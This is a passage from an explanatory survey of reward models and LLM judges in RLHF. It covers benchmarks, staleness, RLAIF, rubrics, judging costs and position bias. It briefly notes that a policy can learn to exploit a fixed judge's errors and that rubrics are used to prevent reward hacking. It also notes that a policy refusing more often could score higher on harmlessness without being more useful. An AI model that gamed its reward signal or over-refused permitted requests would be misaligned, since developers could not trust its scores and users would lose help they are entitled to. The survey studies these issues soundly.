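Wang and colleagues compared GRAM with scalar models and simpler generative models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on the same 400,000 pairs. The first column of results below uses new pairs from the same source as the training data. The other two use separate benchmarks to test how well the models generalise.

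| Reward model | Same source | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Scalar, regularised | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Generative, second stage only | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The plain generative model did worse than the plain scalar model on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. GRAM did better than either of them on both kinds of data. On familiar data, GRAM scored lower than a scalar model regularised with an extra loss term for imitating good responses, but with a 3-billion-parameter base model, GRAM scored 70.6% and the regularised model 65.6%.

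Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models overfit because mapping one response to one number is too easy for a large network. Reading two responses and an instruction is harder, which may force the model to learn more general patterns. They didn't test this explanation directly.

The first stage also reduces the number of labels needed for a new task. After further training on 3,000 human comparisons of summaries, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy on summarisation, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on all 92,000 comparisons. This may be more useful than the benchmark scores to a developer with a small annotation budget.

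However, GRAM is more complex than the scalar model. Each score takes two passes over a longer text, and writing the reference response is extra work. The score also depends on the reference. If the reference is poor, most of the policy's responses will probably score close to 1, making them hard to tell apart.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Other generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns prompts, including those without a checkable answer, into judging tasks with a known correct verdict, so that a program can reward the model for getting it right. The models learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses before deciding. Some versions compare pairs of responses, and others score single responses.

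The usual reward in such training is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck. Suppose it judges 60% of the pairs correctly through sound reasoning and guesses on the rest. It will get 80% right, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. Those guesses earn the full reward, and so does any faulty reasoning that came before them.

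The problem is common in practice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' written critiques with human ones. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to reason. Another language model made the comparisons, so these figures are approximate. The paper proposes an extra reward when the verdict is correct and the critique makes the same main points as the human one. This improved accuracy, but it requires people to write critiques, which is much slower than choosing between two responses.

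A reward model's flawed reasoning also seems to affect the policy trained with it. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of generative reward models' verdicts only weakly predicted the performance of policies trained with them. A score that also reflected whether the reasons behind each verdict were sound predicted policy performance much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.

### Staleness

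A reward model, whether or not it writes reasons, learns from earlier models' responses and then has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. Tang and colleagues' proxy, for example, became less accurate during online training.

Collecting more labels on the same kind of responses may not help. Suppose readers like up to three worked examples in an explanation and find more than that tedious. The labelled responses contain at most two, and the reward model is so simple that it can only learn whether more examples are better or worse. It will learn that more are better, and a million extra labels on similar responses won't change that. The policy then starts to include six examples, and its scores keep rising even though readers find the explanations tedious.

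*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general version of this argument. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to one policy's responses usually differs from the best fit to another's. Training can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and reinforcement learning. A large network can represent the preference for three examples, but it can't learn where the preference reverses from labels on responses with two or fewer.

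Staleness can also make scores less informative. *MetaRM* (2024) sampled two responses from the policy for each of 1,000 prompts and measured the difference in their rewards. These differences became less spread out as training went on, which the paper attributes to the reward model's failure to distinguish between the new responses. Some of this effect could instead arise because training often makes a policy's responses more alike, and similar responses should get similar scores.

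### How RewardBench 2 tests reward models

Running a full training experiment for every candidate reward model would be slow and expensive, so developers rely on benchmarks. RewardBench 2 gives the reward model prompts with four responses each, one of which is correct, and counts how often the correct response gets the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties, where each prompt has several equally good answers. If the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, for example, a reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores, both higher than the score of any wrong answer. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a model is less likely to have already trained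 on them.

In mid-2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had the highest score, 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5%. Gemini was far better at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but worse at safety and staying on topic. Stronger general models have appeared since, so the ranking may have changed.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. They used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses per prompt, generated by the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B. Average results on seven tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. A developer who wants a reward model for choosing among responses can therefore use the benchmark as a guide.

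### High scores and poor training

The results for PPO were very different. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with 17 reward models and measured its average performance on nine tasks. The model scored 54.1 before this training, and the version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO scored 60.3. The table shows some of the results. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

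| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
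| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Nine of the reward models had a Tülu base, normal labels and training prompts similar to those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. A better benchmark score made no visible difference above a fairly low threshold, though scores below that threshold did identify reward models that would do badly.

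The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at best-of-16 selection. Yet PPO with these models produced some of the weakest policies, and the policy trained with the top scorer barely improved on the starting model. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, also produced lower-scoring policies, at 57.0 and 58.5.

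Malik and colleagues describe reward models with a Tülu base as "on-policy", meaning that the reward model comes from the same lineage as the policy it trains, not that the data come from the current policy. The Tülu and Llama Instruct lineages are close, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their post-training.

Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the mismatched reward models using a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. This tested whether a difference in reward scale could explain the gap, since a penalty that suits one reward model may be too strong or too weak for another. They also found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tülu policy towards Llama-like responses, but they didn't test whether this harms training.

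The result for prompts is also hard to interpret. The Tülu data include responses from the same Tülu model that PPO started from, so training a reward model only on Skywork's data changed the responses as well as the prompts. Some of that reward model's disadvantage might be staleness that was present before PPO began. Staleness can't explain all the results, because one of the Llama-based models was trained on the Tülu data and still did badly.

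The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models with one alternative base, all tested on one policy. It is a good reason to test a reward model before relying on it, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model scores only the kinds of response the policy already generates. PPO moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. This may be why a single benchmark can predict a reward model's performance well in best-of-N sampling but badly in PPO.

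*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), however, argues that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to training results, partly because it counts harmless and damaging errors equally. For example, ranking two responses wrongly does little harm if the policy almost never writes either of them. The paper's alternative measures, which account for harm, usually predicted training results better, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

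Benchmark accuracy can also hide how fragile a correct ranking is. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines how a reward model's confidence changes when a prompt contains typos or a response is formatted differently. If a typo lowers the estimated probability that the better response wins from 95% to 55%, the model still ranks that response first, so its accuracy is unchanged, but it now barely separates the two.

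Matching the benchmark more closely to the task may improve predictions of training results more than a better formula would. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu starting model with GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on CARE, the paper's own test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. The reward models had various base models, so a benchmark can still predict training results in some cases despite a mismatch in lineage.

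### Keeping the reward model up to date

The most direct way to fix a stale reward model is to retrain it on the policy's newer responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) does this once, after an ordinary round of RLHF, using samples from the trained policy, and then trains the policy again. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model continually during PPO, so that what it learned from older pairs carries over to the policy's current responses. In its experiments, the policy's true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model.

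Retraining with new human labels provides the most information, but it brings back the delay and expense that developers use a reward model to avoid. With Asghari and colleagues' periodic method, people would need about 427 hours to label each new batch, at a minute per comparison. Their online version avoids such long waits but needs labellers available throughout the run.

Updating the reward model and the policy together also carries a risk. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a reward model trained only on old data is likely to score new responses inaccurately, but one trained on the policy's own responses gets no data on the kinds of response the policy doesn't produce. If an early error leads the policy to stop using a good style of answer, that style disappears from the data, and further feedback may never correct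 the error. Exploration methods can reduce this risk.

Matching the reward model to the policy's lineage is cheaper because developers can reuse published preference data and pay only for training, not for new labels. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model. But developers will have to train a new reward model whenever they switch to a policy from another lineage, and it may score lower on benchmarks than the one they could have downloaded.

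## The case for prompting a language model as judge

A developer who prompts a general language model to rank responses doesn't have to train a new scorer for every new policy. The judge needs instructions instead of preference data, and editing those instructions changes what the policy learns. Training on a model's preferences is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trace it to Constitutional AI, a 2022 Anthropic method that trained a reward model on a mix of human and AI preferences.

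### From a prompt to a preference

Lee and colleagues' prompt opens with instructions describing the task and may include worked examples. It then presents the text to judge, with its two candidate responses, and ends with a short cue such as "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next token is "1" or "2".

The probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" carry more information than its written answer alone. Suppose it gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing these two probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the judge only slightly favours the first response. Like Guo and colleagues, Lee and colleagues average the results over both orders of the responses.

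A judge's narrow preferences are less reliable. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdict tokens, which is 0.41 for a 60–40 split and 4.6 for a 99–1 split. When Qwen3-14B judged pairs from a large preference dataset, its accuracy rose sharply with this gap. A developer could therefore give close verdicts less weight in training, much as Afzali and colleagues did with small differences between reward-model scores.

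### Scoring one response at a time

A judge can also rate a single response. Lee and colleagues ask for a rating from 1 to 10 and average the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability:

s(y | x) = 1 · P(1 | x, y) + 2 · P(2 | x, y) + … + 10 · P(10 | x, y)

Suppose the judge gives a summary a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. The score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. A second summary, with chances of 10%, 50% and 40%, scores 7.3. Both would get a 7 if the judge wrote only its most likely rating. Lee and colleagues then rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1, which turns these two into about 0.36 and 0.40.

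Weighted scores can still bunch together. *AffectOmni* (2026), which trains models to interpret emotion in social scenes and art, shows the judge all the responses to a prompt at once. The judge has to compare them before scoring each one.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, measured how often ten language models agreed with human labels. The models agreed more often when they scored each response in isolation than when they chose between two responses, in all 28 comparisons reported. The table shows the results for three of the models.

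| Judge and method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, scores | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, pairs | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4, scores | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4, pairs | 72.9% | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, scores | 67.3% | 72.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 61.4% |

Part of the difference may come from how He and colleagues handled the order of responses. They averaged the agreement rate over both orders, so a judge that picks the first response both times gets half a point for that pair. Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities first, so the stronger of the two preferences determines the result. Their method would probably raise the pairwise figures, though perhaps not above the scores.

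Whether the judge gave pairwise verdicts or scores made little difference to the trained policies. With GPT-4-Turbo as evaluator, online DPO trained on pairwise verdicts had win rates of 78.5% on summarisation, 89.8% on helpfulness and 83.6% on harmlessness. RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group, reached 80.2%, 88.3% and 84.6% using the judge's scores. PPO also used scores but did worse on all three tasks, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than the form of the signal.

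### Asking for an explanation first

Lee and colleagues run the judge twice to get an explanation. They first prompt it to say which summary is better and why, with attention to coherence, accuracy and coverage. They then add its explanation to the original prompt and compute the preference from the token probabilities, as before.

With PaLM 2-L as judge, giving detailed instructions and asking for an explanation raised agreement with human labels on summarisation only a little, from 76.1% with basic instructions to 78.0%. Worked examples were unreliable. Two of them raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but adding eight to the detailed instructions for summarisation lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The size of the judge mattered far more. Agreement on summarisation fell to 73.8% with the smaller PaLM 2-S and to 62.7% with the even smaller PaLM 2-XS.

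Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an earlier estimate that human annotators agree with one another on 73 to 77% of pairs in this dataset. The comparison makes the judge look better than it should, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident.

More recent models seem to gain more from reasoning. CAMEL is a 14-billion-parameter generative reward model that gives a one-token verdict and can then reconsider it. On RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose scorers that reward style over substance, it was 74.8% accurate from the first token and 84.2% accurate after reconsidering. CAMEL was specially trained for this. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, however, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got 88.1% by only prompting DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model.

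None of the eight scalar reward models in Zhu and colleagues' comparison scored above 73.8% on RM-Bench, but two older prompted judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 72.5% and 61.0%. Prompting a general model therefore does not guarantee accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1's lead probably comes largely from its reasoning.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared the two sources of labels by training two reward models on the same pairs, one with the original human labels and one with labels from PaLM 2-L. They then used each reward model to train a PaLM 2-XS policy with reinforcement learning, and human raters evaluated the results.

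| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the starting model, summarisation | 71% | 73% | – |
| Preferred to the starting model, helpfulness | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless responses | 88% | 76% | 64% |

Raters preferred the policy trained with AI labels to the one trained with human labels 50% of the time on summarisation and 52% on helpfulness, which is effectively a tie. Lee and colleagues estimate that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

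The judge disagreed with people on more than a fifth of the summaries, yet the policy trained on its labels was as good as one trained on human labels. One possible reason is that human labels contain mistakes too, and a reward model averages over many labels from either source. Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

The harmlessness result needs more caution, because raters judged only whether each response was harmful. A policy that refused more often would score higher without being more useful. In He and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of task, policies trained online with a judge gave responses averaging about 50 characters or fewer, against 115 for offline DPO. A response that short can be little more than a polite refusal. Lee and colleagues' policies may have behaved differently, but we can't tell from the harmlessness rate alone.

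### Scoring without a reward model in between

In the experiment above, the judge labelled pairs before training, and a reward model learned to imitate it. Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge's 1–10 scores directly as rewards during training. To save computation, they used PaLM 2-XS as the judge, a small model the same size as the policy.

On summarisation, raters preferred the policy trained directly on the judge's scores to the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge. When raters saw the two policies' summaries side by side, they preferred those from the directly trained policy 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward model copies the judge imperfectly and becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

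The judge's task also differed between the two methods. It compared pairs of responses to train the reward model, but rated responses in direct scoring. If PaLM 2-XS was better at rating responses than at comparing them, like the models in He and colleagues' study, that could explain some of the difference.

Guo and colleagues found a larger advantage in a four-way comparison of summaries. Raters chose online DPO, with PaLM 2-L labelling fresh pairs, 58% of the time. They chose offline DPO 7% of the time, RLHF 6% and RLAIF with a reward model 3%, and judged the remaining 26% a tie. But the methods differed in training algorithm as well as labeller, and online DPO produced longer summaries.

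All these results come from PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model that is far weaker than current models. A more recent study, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (June 2026), trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, in addition to its experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5. The percentages below give each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on scores from a much stronger Claude Opus model.

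| Source of rewards | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the policy, prompted | 8% | 39% |
| Same model, prompted with rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on Opus's gradings | 80–100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting for scorers of the same size, but the Opus model whose gradings served as the standard was itself prompted, with simple, open-ended instructions. The experiment therefore supports using a strong judge and shows that a small model can learn to imitate one. Scorers fine-tuned on Opus's full written gradings were much more robust than those trained only on its numerical scores.

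This may explain why distillation looked bad in Lee and colleagues' study and good in this one. Copying a judge into another model of the same size risks losing accuracy and gains little except speed. When the judge is much stronger than any scorer that is practical to run throughout training, an imperfect copy of it may still be far better than prompting a small model.

### Changing the criteria by editing the prompt

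A judge has no training set of earlier policy responses to fall out of date. It was trained on a much wider range of text, so a new style of answer is less likely to be unfamiliar. The judge can still be wrong about new responses, and a policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge's errors too.

Developers can also directly control what training rewards by changing the prompt. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length of the policy's responses fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and their quality was still better than the starting model's. A reward model would need new labels and another training run to have the same effect.

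A judge's prompt is easy to edit, but an edit can change the judge in unintended ways. Frick and colleagues saw this when different instructions made Claude 3.5 less accurate. In practice, a developer who edits a prompt still needs a few human-labelled examples to check whether the new version is better.

### Written rubrics

A judge asked "Which response is better?" has to decide what counts as good. A rubric gives it a list of criteria instead. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) advises that each criterion should cover one idea, have a yes-or-no answer and include enough detail for a grader with no outside knowledge. For example, "Response is less than 500 words long" is better than "Response is too verbose".

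*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses rubrics to train agents that research a question and write a report. A general model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, checks the report against one criterion at a time. For a factual criterion, the prompt includes supporting evidence and an instruction not to give credit for merely mentioning related topics. The judge gives a whole-number score from 0 to 4, which the method divides by 4. A report with scores of 4, 4, 2 and 1 on four equally weighted criteria would get 0.69.

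Breaking the question down into a rubric of separate criteria makes the judge's work easier to check. If a response scores badly, the developer can see which criterion it failed and whether the judge was right. Experts can also write the criteria once instead of reading thousands of responses. But training doesn't reward the policy for improvements that the rubric leaves out.

Writing a separate rubric for every prompt takes time, so developers often have a language model do it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instructs the model to base each criterion on a stated requirement, an implied requirement or a likely failure, and not to give credit for length or polish unless the prompt calls for it. A judge then marks two responses as passing or failing each criterion and picks an overall winner in a single call. The paper aims to close the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics.

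Rubrics don't help every judge. In the experiments with Claude and Qwen, Opus wrote rubrics after comparing its own grades for ten responses with the smaller model's. Qwen3-8B improved a lot with the rubrics, and most of the improvement came from the first version. Haiku did no better with rubrics than with the original prompt, perhaps because it already applied similar criteria.

### When the policy is its own judge

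The judge can be the same model as the policy. Lee and colleagues used one model as both the judge and the starting policy in their helpfulness experiment, and raters preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66% of the time. The policy improved without help from a stronger model, which is possible if judging a response is easier than writing one.

Developers can keep the judge fixed or let it change with the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline in which a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B scores each response separately. This baseline adapts the "self-rewarding" method, in which the policy itself originally provided the scores. A changing judge may improve as the policy does, but its standards can also drift.

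*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes how a large commercial model judges some of its own responses. Programs check the model's work on tasks with verifiable answers. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 generates several responses and ranks them by comparing pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics set out the general values Moonshot wants the assistant to have, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators write others for particular kinds of request.

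Besides prompting K2 to judge, Moonshot trained it to do so, starting with preference datasets during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the judge further on K2's responses to tasks with verifiable answers. The idea is that learning to recognise correct mathematics or working code will also make the model better at judging essays. That is plausible for factual accuracy and careful reasoning, but less obviously so for taste.

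*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with the policy itself, which judges responses against rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to write and to judge, and the developers report needing only a small set of human annotations. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a related approach in Kimi K3, K2's successor, where a judge that can act as an agent writes a rubric and ranks the responses in a tournament.

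These systems show that major developers now trust language models' judgements enough to train on them at scale. They are weaker evidence for purely prompted judges, since K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were both trained to judge. That training makes them closer to generative reward models, even though they take instructions as a prompted judge does.

### What judging costs

Scoring eight responses to a prompt takes eight passes through a scalar reward model. A judge that compares every pair in both orders needs 8 × 7 = 56 calls, and each call is much slower if the judge writes out its reasoning. RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B, a generative reward model in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, wrote roughly 1,000 tokens per verdict. At that rate, a judge would generate about 56,000 tokens to rank the responses to one prompt, while the scalar reward model generates none.

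Xu and colleagues had access to a hosted copy of DeepSeek-R1 that could process 200 requests a minute. At that rate, all 7,168 calls for a batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each would take about 36 minutes, delaying every policy update by that long. More hardware would shorten the delay but cost more money.

Other ways of using a judge need fewer calls. Rating eight responses separately takes eight calls, and AffectOmni's method of scoring them together takes one, although the prompt is much longer. A knockout tournament needs seven comparisons, or 14 if each pair is judged in both orders, but establishes only the winner. Rubrics can raise the number of calls again. With ten criteria and a separate call for each, eight responses need 80 calls.

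Whether a judge is cheaper than a reward model depends partly on the length of the run. A reward model's labels and training are a one-off cost, whereas a judge's cost grows with every response. A judge could easily be cheaper for a short run or a task that may soon change. For a long run with millions of responses, a reward model or a small scorer trained to imitate the judge is the better choice.

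### Calling the judge only when the reward model is uncertain

Xu and colleagues use a fast reward model for familiar comparisons and send the rest to an LLM judge. Their reward model takes both responses as input and estimates the difference in reward. They avoided models that score each response separately because one such model could score every response ten points higher than another and still produce the same preferences, so the difference between their scores would be a poor measure of uncertainty.

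A comparison can be uncertain because people disagree about it or because the reward model wasn't trained on anything like it. A judge can do little about disagreement, so the method measures how unfamiliar a pair is by comparing the reward model's internal representation of it with those of the training pairs. The uncertainty score is close to 1 for familiar pairs and rises for unfamiliar ones. Pairs that score above a chosen threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, which picks the better response or calls a tie.

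The method converts each verdict into a reward difference by treating the judge's preference as nearly certain. If the preferred response is assigned a 99% probability of being better, the difference is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, while a tie counts as zero. RLOO then averages a response's differences from the others in its group. Suppose the reward model confidently scores a response 1.2 and 0.4 above two others, and the judge prefers it to a third. The average is (1.2 + 0.4 + 4.6) / 3 = 2.07. If the judge had called a tie, the average would have been 0.53, so a single verdict can greatly change the update.

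The reward model was built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on only 6,766 preference pairs. The table shows how its accuracy changed as the judge took over more of the comparisons.

| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| Most uncertain, about 10% | 89.2% | 71.6% |
| Most uncertain, about 25% | 90.6% | 76.6% |
| Most uncertain, about 43% | 91.6% | 81.9% |
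| Random, about 43% | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 43% of pairs to the judge achieved most of the possible improvement on RewardBench, an older benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning. This took 609 seconds, compared with 107 for the reward model alone and 1,113 for the judge alone. On RM-Bench, where the reward model was much weaker, sending the same share achieved about 70% of the possible improvement.

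Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. With the reward model alone, its Arena-Hard score rose from 24.5 to 28.1. The score rose to 29.8 when the most uncertain 18% of pairs were sent to the judge, and to 28.5 when a similar number of random pairs were sent instead. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, the model scored 25.4% with the reward model alone, 26.5% with uncertain pairs sent to the judge and 26.0% with random ones.

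The run that sent 18% of pairs to the judge made 21,363 calls. At 200 requests a minute, these would take a little under two hours, compared with almost ten for all of the roughly 117,000 pairs. However, the improvement in the policy was small compared with the improvement in benchmark accuracy. Some of the policy's improvement may also reflect preferences that the judge shares with the evaluators, because Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval also use language models to evaluate responses. Without a run in which DeepSeek-R1 ranked every pair, it is hard to tell how much better the policy could have become.

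CAMEL applies a similar rule within a single model. It accepts its one-token verdict if the odds are at least 148 to 1 and otherwise reconsiders. Averaged over three benchmarks, its accuracy was 76.8% without reconsidering, 81.1% with this rule and 82.9% when it always reconsidered. Xu and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs could also go to human annotators, whose labels would help retrain the reward model on unfamiliar kinds of response.

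## Position bias in LLM judges

When an LLM judge compares two responses, it may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. This tendency is called position bias. Guo and colleagues and Lee and colleagues therefore showed their judges every pair in both orders. This doubles the number of judgements, so developers need to know how large the bias is and how it affects training labels.

### Two measures that can disagree

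To detect position bias, researchers usually show a judge the same pair of responses twice, swapping their order the second time. They then report either the overall bias or the flip rate. The overall bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the response shown first. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap.

Suppose a judge always picks the response listed first in 10% of pairs and the one listed second in another 10%. In the remaining 80%, it picks the same response in both orders. Across both orders, the first position wins half of all verdicts, so the overall bias is zero. But the flip rate is 20%, because swapping the order changes the verdict in the first two groups of pairs.

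If f is the share of pairs in which the first position always wins, and s the share in which the second always wins, then

overall bias = |f − s| / 2

flip rate = f + s

With f = 20% and s = 0, the flip rate is still 20%, but the overall bias is 0.10. A large overall bias therefore implies a high flip rate, but when the overall bias is small, the flip rate can be high or low.

### How often the order changes the verdict

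*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, using MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human preference labels. Overall bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 had an overall bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest bias, 0.125, although it is from the same family as the least biased judge. The bias of a model released since the audit may therefore differ from its predecessor's. Providers can also update a hosted model without notice.

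Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdict every time. Of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts but had the largest position bias.

The overall figures need some caution because the judges could also call a tie. If every verdict named a winner, the overall bias couldn't exceed half the flip rate, yet Qwen 3 8B had an overall bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 18.9%. Ties may explain the excess if each one counts as a verdict that the first response didn't win. An impartial judge that calls 10% of pairs ties would then pick the first response in only 45% of verdicts, for an apparent bias of 0.05.

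MiniMax M2.7 had a small overall bias of 0.020 but a flip rate of 18.1%, much like the judge in the example above. It was also the least repeatable of the 17 judges, so some of its verdicts would probably have changed even without a swap.

Other studies have found much higher flip rates, especially for small models:

- Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.
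- Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured flips on 1,120 pairs for Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
- Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested seven models on creative writing and medical reviews thousands of tokens long.

The table also includes results on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark in which one response is objectively correct.

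| Study | Material | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | 3.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 18.9% (Qwen 3 8B) |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench | 2.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.0% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Shaik and colleagues | MT-Bench | 17.2% (Qwen3-4B) | 37.9% (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| Shaik and colleagues | JudgeBench | 31.5% (Qwen3-4B) | 50.4% (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| Feng and colleagues | Mixed user questions | 25.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 76.2% (Llama 3 8B) |
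| Chen and colleagues | Creative writing | 10.6% (Kimi-K2.6) | 78.7% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Chen and colleagues | Medical reviews | 21.1% (Qwen3-32B) | 55.6% (GPT-5.2) |

The studies define a flip slightly differently. For example, Feng's team counts a change from a win to a tie, while Chen's team counts only contradictory preferences. Even so, two studies found similar flip rates for Qwen3-8B, the only model they both tested. It changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs in the audit, and on 17.3% and 37.3% in the experiments by Shaik and colleagues, who used a different prompt.

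The task can matter as much as the model. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 12.7% on MT-Bench, 38.0% on JudgeBench and 78.7% on creative writing. Chen's team also tested some models outside the audit, whose flip rates on creative writing ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 62.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GLM-5.1 at 17.9%. Developers should therefore measure a judge's flip rate on the kind of responses it will label.

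The audit switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering, so their usual flip rates may differ. But reasoning doesn't always lower the flip rate. Qwen3-32B's was higher with reasoning than without it on both creative writing (21.3% versus 16.0%) and medical reviews (37.8% versus 21.1%).

### Why close pairs flip

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied more than 150,000 judgements by 15 judges in *Judging the Judges*. They found that position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two responses, but only weakly on the length of the text.

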